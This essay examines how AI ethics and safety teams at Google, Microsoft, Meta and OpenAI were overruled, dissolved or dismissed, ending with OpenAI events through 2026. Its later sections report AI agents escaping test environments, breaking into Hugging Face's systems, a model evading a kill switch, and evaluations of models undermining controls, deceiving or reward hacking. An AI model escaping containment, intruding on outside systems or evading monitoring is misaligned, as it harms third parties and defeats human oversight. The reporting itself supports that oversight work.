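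The team was part of Google's research division, and its members needed the company's approval before they submitted a paper anywhere. Like Facebook's integrity engineers, they had to satisfy reviewers elsewhere in the company and carried the burden of proof. In November 2020 managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper, and by early December she no longer worked there. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* printed one email from Gebru and another from Jeff Dean, the head of Google Research. They disagree on most points:

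| | Gebru's account | Dean's account |
|---|---|---|
| Before submission | More than 30 researchers had the paper for comment, and public relations and policy staff had known of it since before she wrote it | Reviewers got it one day before the deadline, although Google requires two weeks, and the authors submitted it without waiting |
| Reasons for withdrawal | A manager could read her a confidential document, but she could not know who had written it | The authors had ignored research on more efficient models and on reducing bias |
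| Her objections | She wrote a detailed reply, and managers ignored it | She said she would leave unless Google met her conditions, which included naming everyone it had consulted |

Both accounts of the review could be true, because sending a paper to 30 colleagues is different from putting it through the formal process. Dean's criticism was a polite version of the charge of zealotry, since he thought the authors had left out evidence against their argument. But authors can usually fix that by discussing the missing research, and Dean wrote that papers often need changes during review. He did not explain why this one had to be withdrawn instead. Gebru wrote that she had asked what she could change.

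Dean wrote that Google accepted Gebru's decision to resign. Gebru said that Google had fired her, and her colleague Alex Hanna, quoted by DatacenterDynamics, also denied that Gebru had resigned. By Dean's account, Gebru had offered to work out a leaving date, but Google ended her employment at once. NDTV reported that Google's message ending her employment criticised an email she had sent to a group for women at the company, in which she told colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity because "it doesn't make a difference". Gebru's description seems more accurate, because an offer to leave later is not an immediate resignation.

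Several well-known AI researchers left Google after Gebru did, and the company dismissed Mitchell in February 2021. Google has since joined the voluntary pledge to set up internal safety teams by the end of 2026.

### Microsoft closes one team and keeps another

Microsoft split its responsible-AI work between a central Office of Responsible AI, which wrote principles and rules, and an ethics and society team of engineers, designers and philosophers, which helped product designers apply them. The team invented a role-playing game called Judgment Call, in which designers imagined how their product might hurt people. *Microsoft Cuts Ethics Squad* places the team in the Cognition group, which built AI services, so it belonged to the group whose products it examined.

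One of Microsoft's responsible AI teams had about 30 members in 2020, but a reorganisation in October 2022 left about seven. Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* quotes a recording of a meeting in which John Montgomery, the corporate vice-president for AI, explained why. He said there was "very very high" pressure from the chief executive, Satya Nadella, and the chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, to get OpenAI's latest models to customers quickly. An employee asked him to reconsider because the team worried about the company's effects on society. He refused, and told the staff, "You don't have the view that I have."

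Montgomery also said that the team was "evolving", with more of its work moving into the product groups. Scott Charney had defended the break-up of Microsoft's security group in 2014 in much the same way. On 6 March 2023, five months after Montgomery's remarks, Microsoft closed what remained of the team during layoffs of 10,000 employees.

Fortune (2023) wrote that it was easy to see the closure as the removal of "bothersome friction" during a race. The recording is strong evidence for this view of the October cuts, because Montgomery himself gave speed as the reason. It is weaker evidence about the final closure, which came when Microsoft was cutting staff across the company.

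The commercial stakes help explain the pressure. Microsoft told investors that each percentage point of the search market it took from Google would bring in $2 billion a year. At that rate, gaining one point a month late would cost about $170 million in revenue. Seven people warning about harm to society could hardly put a comparable dollar figure on that harm.

They did try to argue in commercial terms. Before Microsoft launched Bing Image Creator, which turns written descriptions into pictures, the team tested it and found that prompts with just an artist's name and a medium, such as "painting", produced convincing imitations. In a memo, the team warned that complaints from artists could damage Microsoft's brand. It proposed blocking living artists' names and creating a marketplace that would offer an artist's own work to anyone who searched for the name.

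Employees said Microsoft did neither and launched the tool in its test countries anyway. Microsoft said it had modified the tool before launch to address the memo's concerns. Both statements could be true if Microsoft made other changes, but the team evidently could not require the ones it had proposed. In February 2023 the picture agency Getty Images sued the maker of another image generator for training it on more than 12 million of the agency's images. The lawsuit showed that the team's worries about artists' rights were plausible.

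Microsoft kept the Office of Responsible AI and said it had increased the number of people working on responsible AI over six years. A former member of the closed team replied that product staff used to read the office's principles and say they didn't know how to apply them to their work. A larger central office would not fix that unless someone in each product group worked out how the principles applied to that group's products.

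Later in 2023, Meta moved the members of its responsible AI team to other groups, after which they could no longer object as a team. It had done the same with Facebook's Civic Integrity staff three years earlier.

### Launches, metrics and reorganisations

These three cases reached the news, so they might be unusual. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) studied more ordinary experience in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewing 25 people, 21 of whom worked on AI ethics. They contacted more than 150 people, but many refused because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers.

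Most of the ethics workers described their colleagues as agreeable. One, Kate (the names are pseudonyms), encouraged this by offering to make the product better and rarely using the words "fairness" or "ethics", much as compliance officers avoided the "e-word". But friendly colleagues still did not change much, and Ali et al. identified three main reasons.

Launch schedules took priority over responsible AI work. Morgan, a former engineer and ethics worker, said that sometimes no vice-president would support the team if it got in the way of a launch. Product teams often asked for advice only after they had trained a model, when changes took the most work. Microsoft's security reviewers had dealt with the same problem by assigning an adviser at the start of a project.

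The second barrier was metrics. James, an intern at a company that depended on engagement, had to look for proof that slowing down harmful content would lose the company less money than not doing so. He saw no such proof while he was there, and without it the company carried on as before. Other ethics workers gave engineers software that compared how well a model worked for different groups of people. The engineers asked whether they needed to reach 80% or 85%, and often nobody could tell them. Google's reliability engineers would have had an answer for reliability, because product managers had already chosen a target. A company could choose one for fairness too, but its staff would first have to agree on what to measure.

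Frequent reorganisations also weakened these teams. James had three bosses in three months and could not find out what earlier staff had tried. Reorganisations are harder on people who have no formal authority and rely on knowing whom to ask than on other employees.

Ali and colleagues also interviewed Siva, a director who did not work on ethics and had never consulted his company's fairness team. He argued that small teams could not audit every product and that launches already went through review. His point about workload was fair, but he also said that ethical problems rarely came up because the company was well managed, although academics had repeatedly criticised racial bias in its algorithms. The researchers then wrote to ten product managers they knew at large technology companies. Six answered, and only one had heard of a responsible AI team at their company. The sample is tiny, but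 it suggests that some of these teams are too little known for colleagues to resent them.

Because the companies had few formal procedures for objecting, employees who objected had to take the risk themselves. Dave had started the AI ethics work at his previous company, but he left because he expected to find a serious problem near a launch and would have no protection if he had to become a whistleblower. Ayesha, a woman of colour, said that the people most committed to the work often came from marginalised groups, and that she felt she had to speak up. Many interviewees mentioned what had happened to Gebru, so people at other companies had come to see her departure as a warning.

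*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics in Technology Companies*, a 2023 Stanford HAI policy brief by the same researchers, proposed regulation that would protect ethics workers and give executives a reason to listen to them. Protection from dismissal would have helped Dave, but it would not have given him the authority to delay a launch.

### Measuring harm without the power to reduce it

For *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer interviewed 26 people who did similar work at eight companies. They found that ethics staff had far more control over measuring a problem than over fixing it. Measuring bias requires little from the product team, whereas reducing it may take time or conflict with another goal. One engineer's team got a fairness metric into their company's system for testing changes, but found it harder to get people to act on the metric.

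Another interviewee joined a major project three months before launch and was told, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think." The company had well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures.

Some ethics staff did not want to make the final decision. The same interviewee was frustrated when product teams cut corners, but thought product managers should decide because they also had to consider cost and usefulness. This is a reasonable division of work if the manager has to answer for the result. If nobody records the decision or reviews it later, the ethics team has only supplied information that the manager was free to ignore.

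Companies with more established responsible AI teams required a review before release, often alongside the existing privacy and security reviews. These reviews were optional at first, and one participant recalled "banging on virtual doors" to get people to come. They became compulsory once senior leaders supported them. Responsible AI staff insisted that product teams make essential changes immediately, but let them make slower ones over later releases.

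Even then, ethics staff had the most success when they could present a problem as a legal risk or a product defect. Ahlawat and colleagues call the result "minimum viable ethics", after the "minimum viable product", the bare-bones first version that software companies release. Problems that were neither rarely got priority. For example, a model that works badly for many paying customers would count as a defect, but one that mainly harms people who never use it might not.

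### More professional, but still a low priority

Deng and colleagues reviewed 161 studies of responsible AI in industry, published between 2019 and August 2025. In the early studies, a few committed employees improvised. They might discover a bias by chance, or start checking for one after a chat with a colleague. Studies from 2023 onwards describe specialist jobs, routine fairness tests and internal audits. Some employees' performance targets now include writing good documentation of how a model behaves.

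Yet more than 120 of the studies, about three-quarters, mention that companies did not prioritize this work over other AI development. Teams were understaffed and had to fit their checks into schedules that others had set. Some staff feared that their reviews were turning into box-ticking. Start-ups found it harder than large companies to spare anyone for the work.

The two findings are compatible because a company can hire specialists and write procedures without letting either delay a product. Deng and colleagues, who also cite Edelman, warn of "symbolic compliance".

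The figure of 120 is weaker evidence than it seems, though, because specialists in almost any field will say that their employer should give them more time and money. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews, with 27 people on average. Only three studied people in their working setting, and only two ran controlled experiments. Budget comparisons or counts of launches that changed after a review would be better evidence of priority.

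Most of the studies had American or European participants, and only nine included participants from Asia. Few looked at generative AI, and Deng and colleagues call for research inside companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Five of the review's nine authors work for Microsoft, and all nine had already published studies of this kind. Both facts might incline them to see progress, but their main finding is unflattering to technology companies.

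The studies propose four ways to win more support:

- make the work easier, with tools that fit engineers' routines and explain what to do about a bad result
- appeal to long-term profit and the company's reputation
- show that customers are asking for it
- point to existing or expected laws.

Researchers disagree most about using profit to justify responsible AI. Some business scholars think companies cannot separate commercial from social interests, and one group wants the financial value of responsible AI to be central to strategy. Others have seen companies adopt fairness tools for publicity, or act ethically only when it was profitable. The critics have the stronger case where a harm falls on people outside the company. If an ethics team justifies its work by profit, a product manager has a good reason to reject any safeguard that loses money, such as hiding like counts, which Meta expected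 to reduce its advertising revenue.

Customer demand is less vague, because a sales team can point to a client who wants to know how a model reaches its decisions. But the people an AI system is used to judge, such as job applicants, are often not the customers.

Legal arguments seem to work well, and even a law that is not yet in force can lead a company to hire staff and write policies. But when a law requires documents, companies may produce little else. Deng and colleagues would rather companies justify their trade-offs and show how they acted on the risks they found. That would at least show what happened after someone overruled an objection. Some of the studies they reviewed also recommend a way to raise concerns outside the company when internal channels fail, but it is still unclear who would run or pay for it.

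### Colleagues who think it does not apply to them

Most of this research gives the ethics workers' side. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (Nahar, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studied the people those workers were trying to persuade. ("RAI" stands for responsible AI.) The study began with about 22 hours of watching meetings and working sessions and talking to staff at one technology organisation, where a supportive governance team provided templates, training and personal coaching.

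The data scientists mostly ignored all this. One filled in the parts of a form that helped with her immediate task and skipped the section on fairness. Another said she would use the assessment templates only if the organisation made her. One team completed them after finishing the work, to show clients that it had complied. When the researchers asked about possible concerns, one data scientist immediately said the project had none.

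These people were unable to see what ethics had to do with them, more than they were hostile to it. Nahar and colleagues suspect that this is partly because news coverage concentrates on race and gender, so engineers whose models involve neither may conclude that they have nothing to check. In the researchers' later trial, a participant who worked on code-generation tools gave the "cliché example" of a system that predicts which prisoners will reoffend, and said that it had nothing to do with code.

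As a remedy, the researchers confronted each engineer with a "sticky story", a short, memorable account of how that engineer's own system might hurt someone. In one example, an AI program that schedules lift repairs puts off repairing the accessible lift because hardly anyone uses it, and the disabled employee who depends on it is trapped for hours. A language model produced the stories by combining different harms with different groups of people, rewriting the results to make them more surprising and concrete, and keeping the two most severe.

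Nahar and colleagues tried this on 29 practitioners, most of whom had no particular commitment to responsible AI. Each first looked for possible harms in their own project without any stories, then did a similar task with either two sticky stories or two ordinary ones that a language model had written from a simple request.

| Average per person | Ordinary stories | Sticky stories |
|---|---|---|
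| Minutes on first task (no stories) | 7.5 | 5.4 |
| Minutes on second task | 8.3 | 16.6 |
| New categories of harm found in second task | 0.31 | 1.38 |

The code-generation engineer had spent two minutes on the first task and found nothing. He called one of the sticky stories "hypothetically possible, but very implausible", but then admitted that a model could fit English too closely and serve other programmers badly. The five participants who already championed responsible AI changed little because they had taken the task seriously from the start.

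The gap between the two groups is large for such a small trial, and differences in experience or prior interest do not explain it. Practice alone cannot explain it either, because both groups did their first task without stories. It is less clear that the effect lasted. Two months later the researchers wrote to 25 participants, and nine replied. The six who had seen sticky stories described changes such as stricter checks on their data, while the other three had made none. People who had made changes were probably more willing to reply.

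The trial also counted the harms people thought of, but did not test whether those harms were likely or whether anyone prevented them. A sticky story makes the consequences of a failure vivid but doesn't show how likely the failure is. The stories are useful for getting engineers to look for problems, but engineers would be right to call an ethics team zealots if it used the stories as evidence for delaying a launch.

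Some of the doubters may have been right about their own projects, and for those projects a long fairness form would be overhead. But people who have never looked for a problem can't easily rule one out. Ali and colleagues heard about a sensible compromise at a few companies, where every product gets a short assessment at the start and only those with a "sensitive use" go to a committee for approval.

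## OpenAI's safety teams, 2020 to 2026

Responsible-AI staff at Google, Microsoft and Meta often had to convince colleagues that a danger existed. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has by contrast said since its early years that its own work might be dangerous. Its mission is to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) in a way that benefits all of humanity. According to Fortune (2024), OpenAI defines AGI as autonomous systems that can do most economically valuable work, and has employed many researchers since its founding to keep such systems from causing a catastrophe. Its safety staff could therefore point to the company's stated mission. Even so, about half of them left within months in 2024, and OpenAI closed or split up four of their teams between May 2024 and August 2026.

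### The 2020 departures and the 2023 board crisis

Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, left in December 2020. He and several colleagues founded Anthropic the following year because they wanted a company that gave more weight to safety. Two of OpenAI's most senior researchers, John Schulman and Jan Leike, joined them in 2024. People who are overruled can leave, but doing so weakens those who stay, because the people who care most about safety are the most likely to go and each departure makes the remaining objectors look more unusual.

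The non-profit board that controlled OpenAI could dismiss the chief executive, which is more power than any safety team has. On 17 November 2023 it dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with the directors. The board gave the staff almost no further explanation, and it lacked the legitimacy among them to make its decision last. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and within five days Altman had his job back. Three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

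Critics of the board called its members "effective altruists" and "doomers", meaning people who expect advanced AI to end in disaster. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money, and many of its members give high priority to the dangers of AI. Two of the departing directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had ties to it. Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, blamed the directors' "religion" of effective altruism in an opinion article.

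The charge did not fit the facts well. A law firm that OpenAI hired to review the affair concluded in March 2024 that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Safety researchers suffered from the episode anyway. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance at OpenAI, told Fortune that the company had lost its safety-minded directors and that people working on AGI safety were increasingly "marginalized".

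Some sceptics had a more serious objection. Axios's *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) describes critics who think that doomsday scenarios flatter AI researchers' egos, and that the real dangers are discrimination, scams and lost jobs. A safety team should be able to answer that argument about priorities, but the argument doesn't address narrower questions, such as whether a company monitors its models properly during testing.

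Calling someone a doomer implies that they object whatever the evidence, and a company could test this against a record of their objections. Suppose that 1% of launches are dangerous and that two reviewers each object to 90% of the dangerous ones. The first reviewer also objects to 80% of the safe launches, so an objection raises the chance of danger only from 1% to 1.1%. The second objects to 20% of the safe ones, so an objection raises it to 4.3%. At the 2% threshold from the earlier example of 20 launches, a manager should overrule the first reviewer and delay the launch when the second objects, but a manager who dismisses both as doomers will ignore the second reviewer too.

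### Twenty per cent of the computers

In July 2023 OpenAI created a superalignment team and gave it four years to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Leike led it with Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who later voted to remove Altman. OpenAI publicly promised the team 20% of its computing power. Lawfare observed that this was not a trivial commitment, since computing is the company's main expense.

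OpenAI's promise was smaller than it sounded, because it covered 20% of the computing power the company had "secured to date", to be dedicated over four years. If the company's capacity doubled every year, a fifth of the 2023 total would be 10% of the total in 2024 and only about 1% in 2027 (20% ÷ 16). The team's job was research, and it had no authority to stop the company from training or releasing a model.

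Fortune later reported that the team never received the promised share of computing power. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team almost immediately. Leike wrote publicly that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and "struggling for compute", and that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman agreed that OpenAI had a lot more to do. Claims about a company's culture are hard to settle, but OpenAI could have settled the one about computing power by publishing how much the team had asked for and how much it got.

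A month before the team ended, OpenAI dismissed two safety researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* reports that the company accused them of leaking information, and describes Aschenbrenner as an ally of Sutskever. Aschenbrenner later said that he had shown outside researchers a safety document after removing a sensitive detail, and that he had also upset managers with a memo to the board about weak security. OpenAI denied that his security concerns had led to his dismissal. A very similar dispute followed in 2026.

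About half of the safety-focused staff had left by August 2024, according to Fortune (2024). The same article reports that Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, often had to settle arguments between safety researchers and the more eager commercial team. She was hardly neutral, because she was responsible for turning the company's research into products. Still, safety researchers knew they could take disputes to her until she also left that September.

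### Four teams closed in just over two years

| Team | Its job | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Find ways to control AI much smarter than people | Dissolved in May 2024, when both leaders left |
| AGI Readiness | Advise on whether OpenAI and the world were prepared for AGI | Disbanded in October 2024, when its leader left |
| Mission Alignment | Promote the company's mission among staff and the public | Disbanded in early 2026 |
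| Preparedness | Test whether models could help cause a catastrophe | Split up in August 2026 |

Miles Brundage, who led the readiness work, wrote when he left that neither OpenAI nor any other leading AI company was ready for AGI. Closing the mission alignment team was a smaller loss, because the team had never checked anyone's work. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that the team's seven employees moved to other teams and that its head, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist". Achiam left OpenAI in July.

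The Preparedness team mattered most to decisions about products. It ran tests under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a policy that sets danger levels for what a model can do in areas such as biology and hacking. A model that reaches the "High" level needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, because it might do harm before release. This puts much of the burden of proof on the people who want to go ahead, since they have to show that the safeguards are good enough. A Safety Advisory Group of employees reviews the test results, but it only advises the executives in line management, who make the final decision under the board's oversight.

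The team had already struggled to keep a leader. One head took over in July 2024 and had stepped down by April 2025 to become an intern and write code again. OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026) says that OpenAI gave the team's duties to other groups. The testing could therefore continue, and might even improve if the testers sat closer to the engineers. Microsoft and Facebook had defended similar changes on those grounds.

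Repeated reorganisation leaves a team little time to build a record of good judgment. Superalignment was planned to last four years but lasted ten months. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* notes that twelve executives had also left OpenAI that year, by Business Insider's count, and cites a Financial Times report that the constant reshuffling had frustrated staff. Some of the instability therefore affected everyone at OpenAI, but safety staff had less formal authority to rely on.

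### Warnings before the summer of 2026

The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) describes emails in which two employees told top executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models would come out on time. According to the two employees, the company added no new security measures.

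Some months later, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company where developers share AI models. (Agents are AI systems that work on a task for long periods without supervision.) OpenAI disclosed this in July. Yang (2026), summarising the Times story for the Chinese site DoNews, refers to more than ten incidents, some involving attempts to enter other organisations' systems without instructions to do so. Google, Meta and Anthropic have also disclosed that their models broke into outside systems, but experts found some of OpenAI's cases the most troubling.

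Reporters saw the emails, so they are unusually good evidence that a warning came first. The claim that nothing changed afterwards depends on the two employees' accounts. It is also unclear how much difference better monitoring would have made, because someone still has to stop a misbehaving agent in time after monitoring detects it. In terms of the inequality epL > D, the two employees were warning about p, the chance of a serious failure, and the executives reportedly responded about D, the cost of delay. A deadline is not a reason to think the risk was low, though the executives may have had other reasons to think so.

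The executives openly gave the schedule as their reason, so this was not quite placation. But the two employees apparently had nobody else to turn to who could order a change. Employees told the Times that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, made most of the daily decisions about security, and that Altman was not closely involved. A security chief who shares such decisions with the president will find it hard to win a dispute when a release date is at stake.

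OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, answered that the company takes every safety report and concern seriously and has internal channels for them. He also said that it had slowed some of its AI development and knew it had to improve faster. Independent researchers said that OpenAI at first disregarded their reports of security holes, while Pusateri said that the company acts on such reports immediately.

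Other staff had worried about theft. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report based on five people familiar with the matter, says employees began raising concerns before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. They told top leaders and the board that outsiders, including foreign governments, could obtain the company's technical secrets fairly easily. Anyone with access to OpenAI's main code repository could see details of many projects unrelated to their own work. Some employees came to think that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security.

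OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate stores with strict access controls, and that the main store does not contain its model weights. A spokeswoman, Elana Widmann, said that the company invests heavily in security and that its recent actions showed the programme "doing its job". The summer's break-ins do not prove the earlier critics right, because they came from agents getting out of OpenAI's systems and the critics had warned about people getting in. In October, however, prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. He has pleaded not guilty.

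The company's strongest response to the security complaints came from a product executive. In August Thibault Sottiaux, who oversees product development, moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security infrastructure, according to one of Reuters' sources. Microsoft's halt in 2002 had worked the same way, because line managers could do overnight what a security team had requested for years. But the same managers can also move the engineers back.

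Employees also appealed to people outside their companies. On 28 July 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, more than a thousand staff of leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Jasmine Wang, a safety researcher at OpenAI, had coined the term "pacing" for slowing the most advanced systems down until safety could catch up. The number of signatories makes it hard to dismiss them as a few zealots, but signing the letter did not give them a say in launch decisions.

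### The August slowdown

On 7 August OpenAI said that it "cannot rule out" critical hacking capabilities in Astra, a model it was about to release (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). Eleven days later it announced wider measures in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, citing the Hugging Face incident and preliminary evidence that Astra "may meet" the Critical threshold. OpenAI had said only that the model might be Critical, although some accounts say that the company rated it so.

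For two weeks, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for succeeding at tasks, on the latest models it meant to release. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks* adds that the largest planned run stayed on hold after that, while smaller runs and tests continued. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, wrote that the company also shifted resources towards safety.

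The words "cannot rule out" reflect a large shift in the burden of proof. In the spring, by the two employees' account, a concern about monitoring was not enough to slow a test. In August, OpenAI slowed down because it could not show that a model was below a threshold. It had already written that threshold into a policy, much as Google's product managers agree on an error budget before anything goes wrong. The staff who wrote the policy and ran the tests can reasonably take some credit, although OpenAI broke up the Preparedness team that same month.

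OpenAI also began to fund the monitoring that the two employees had found inadequate. Liu (2026), in the Chinese business newspaper Yicai, reports that the new system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of suspicious activity. OpenAI estimated that monitoring would add about 20% to the computing used by the monitored models. This happens to be the same share that it once promised the superalignment team, but the computing for monitoring grows with the work being monitored. If OpenAI trains and tests twice as much, it has to monitor twice as much, whereas a fixed allowance would become a smaller share of its total computing.

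There are reasons to be less impressed by the pause. The break-in had become world news by then, so executives had stronger reasons to act than their own staff's advice. Altman said that the company still expected to release a new model soon and that the pause would affect later ones. Liu quotes sceptics who thought that companies might learn to blame safety when a training run was going badly, and who pointed out that outsiders had no way to check. OpenAI's revenue had grown more slowly than investors hoped, to $6.7 billion in the second quarter, and its operating loss was $12.3 billion. Under that pressure, pausing for safety would be a commercial sacrifice, but safety could also be a convenient excuse for a pause made for other reasons.

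Later events support the company's explanation. On 1 September OpenAI said that only a limited group of testers would get Astra's strongest hacking functions (Fried, 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*). A failed training run would probably not have produced a finished product with functions to hold back. However, the August safeguards were not sufficient. On 20 September another model got out of a restricted training environment, and TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reports that the kill switch failed to shut it down. OpenAI again paused the training of its most powerful models.

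### Three dismissals

On 1 October The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Wang. Two of them had helped to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI had let two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, examine its internal records for the same purpose, and Korbak was their technical contact. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) gives the fullest account of what each of the three said about the reasons:

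| | Reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | He never shared the company's intellectual property |
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | OpenAI gave him no details and put nothing in writing |
| Wang | She accessed an executive's email | She had once needed access for work and could not get the IT staff to remove it |

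Korbak also said talking to METR was his job (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). In their joint letter, the three said Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believed OpenAI had dismissed them for putting safety before its near-term corporate interests.

OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and called this a breach of trust. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It told NPR that each had broken the rules more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. It also released a memo to staff in which a research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

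The same memo "strongly" agreed with the three's recommendations that OpenAI keep working with outside researchers, preserve people's ability to monitor what models do, and support open discussion between its own safety researchers and others. So the two sides disagree about conduct but have no stated disagreement about policy, and most of the relevant facts are still private. OpenAI has not said publicly what information the three mishandled, who received it or which procedure they ignored. It may have legal reasons for withholding these details, or may want to protect the information itself.

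Achiam, the former head of mission alignment, took a sensible position between the two. The Chinese technology site ifanr (2026) reported him as saying that safety researchers should not have unlimited freedom to disclose technical secrets, but that the kind of information involved was crucial to judging such a drastic step. Sending an outside investigator a list of unreleased products would be very different from sending the logs the investigator had come to read.

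Both sides could also be partly right, since employees can break a rule and managers can enforce it more strictly against people who annoy them. To find out, someone independent would have to compare these cases with those of other employees who had handled sensitive information in the same way. Some individual claims would be simple to check, because Wang's requests to the IT staff and anyone's use of the executive's inbox should have left records.

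According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), the letter warned that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to work in ways that had been "an integral part of working at OpenAI". This could happen even if OpenAI acted fairly, because a researcher who knows that three colleagues lost their jobs over contact with outsiders, but not what they did wrong, will avoid a lot of harmless contact to be safe. OpenAI could reduce that fear without revealing any secrets by telling staff exactly what they may share with an evaluator and who can approve it.

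### A resignation from the launch team

Two days after the first reports of the dismissals, The Atlantic published an essay by David Robinson, who had just left OpenAI after three and a half years. Robinson had led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches, so he knew the company's formal procedures well. No report has linked his departure to the dismissals.

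Robinson argued that new rules would not be enough because OpenAI's "culture is broken". He wrote that the company had thrived by trial and error, which it calls "iterative deployment". It releases a system, looks for problems and improves the safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) reports his view that this approach "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures were growing as systems became more capable. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) adds that he wanted AI companies to resemble nuclear power plants and busy airports, which have several layers of protection against human error.

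Trial and error suits the small, reversible failures that Google's error budgets cover. Robinson argues that it becomes dangerous when single failures get larger. If a company learns enough to halve its failures, but each one does ten times as much damage, the total harm is five times as great. One weakness in his comparison with nuclear plants is that their operators know in detail how a reactor behaves, while nobody yet understands AI agents nearly as well. Robinson recognised this and called for a new science of controlling agents.

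OpenAI answered that it continues to strengthen its safety and security practices. Some readers were harsher, and ifanr quotes one who wanted everyone who leaves an AI company for reasons of conscience to disclose how many shares they hold and how many they have sold. That would be useful to know, but a former employee who still owns shares loses money if a public warning lowers their value, and one who has sold them can speak frankly without that risk. In either case, the argument about trial and error has to be judged on its merits.

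Before he resigned, Robinson had written rules that put the burden of proof on the people who wanted to release a model, and he had documented how OpenAI followed them. He still concluded that the rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care. A policy threshold can stop a model that crosses it, but it doesn't help an employee who thinks the tests are too hurried.

### The board's safety committee

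OpenAI does have a body above its executives that can hear such concerns. In May 2024, weeks after the end of the superalignment team, it created a Safety and Security Committee, which Altman was to lead. *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees* (Morris, 2024) presented the committee as a replacement for the team he had just dismantled. A committee led by the chief executive could hardly act as a check on him. That September, OpenAI removed Altman from the committee and made it an independent part of the board under Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. It also gave the committee authority to delay a release until the company had dealt with a safety concern.

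On paper, this is a better arrangement than most safety staff have had. The committee does not depend on a product manager for its budget, and it can stop a launch. But its members are part-time directors who rely on employees to tell them what is going wrong. Its power covers only releases, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during a test. The three dismissed researchers addressed their letter to this committee, the Safety Advisory Group and a Mission Advisory Council, but the public answers came from the company and its research leadership. If the committee investigated the dismissals and published even a short finding, employees would have a better idea of whether it could protect them.

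### Assessors inside the company

On 12 September Altman promised to give outside evaluators "employee level" access, as Anthropic had already pledged. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Balesni had feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to cut ties with METR, but it did not.

The agreements are narrower than Altman's promise. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months, with access limited to an agreed scope. They will look for signs that models try to undermine the controls on themselves or on their successors, and will ask four questions:

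- whether training rewards such behaviour
- whether tests can bring it out
- whether it happens when OpenAI's own staff use the models
- whether the models' reasoning would give it away.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a shorter project. Transluce staff will work on site for six weeks and examine how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a reward without doing the task properly). This is close to the two employees' worry, because a company that relies on poor tests will think its models are safer than they are.

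All four organisations can publish their findings independently, but under the terms in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company can remove confidential information and ask for a delay. How it uses those rights matters a great deal, since the most serious findings may also contain the most confidential details. Apollo has some protection because it insisted on what it calls "meta-transparency", the right to explain in public the conditions and limits of its work. If OpenAI kept Apollo's evaluators away from something important, Apollo could say so publicly, even if it could not describe what was there.

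NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than the access Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to admit them. But he thought the company was retreating from its September pledge, because it now described the pilot as a way of keeping its commitments under a White House accord and did not mention what Altman had said. He hoped the pilot would lead to fuller access.

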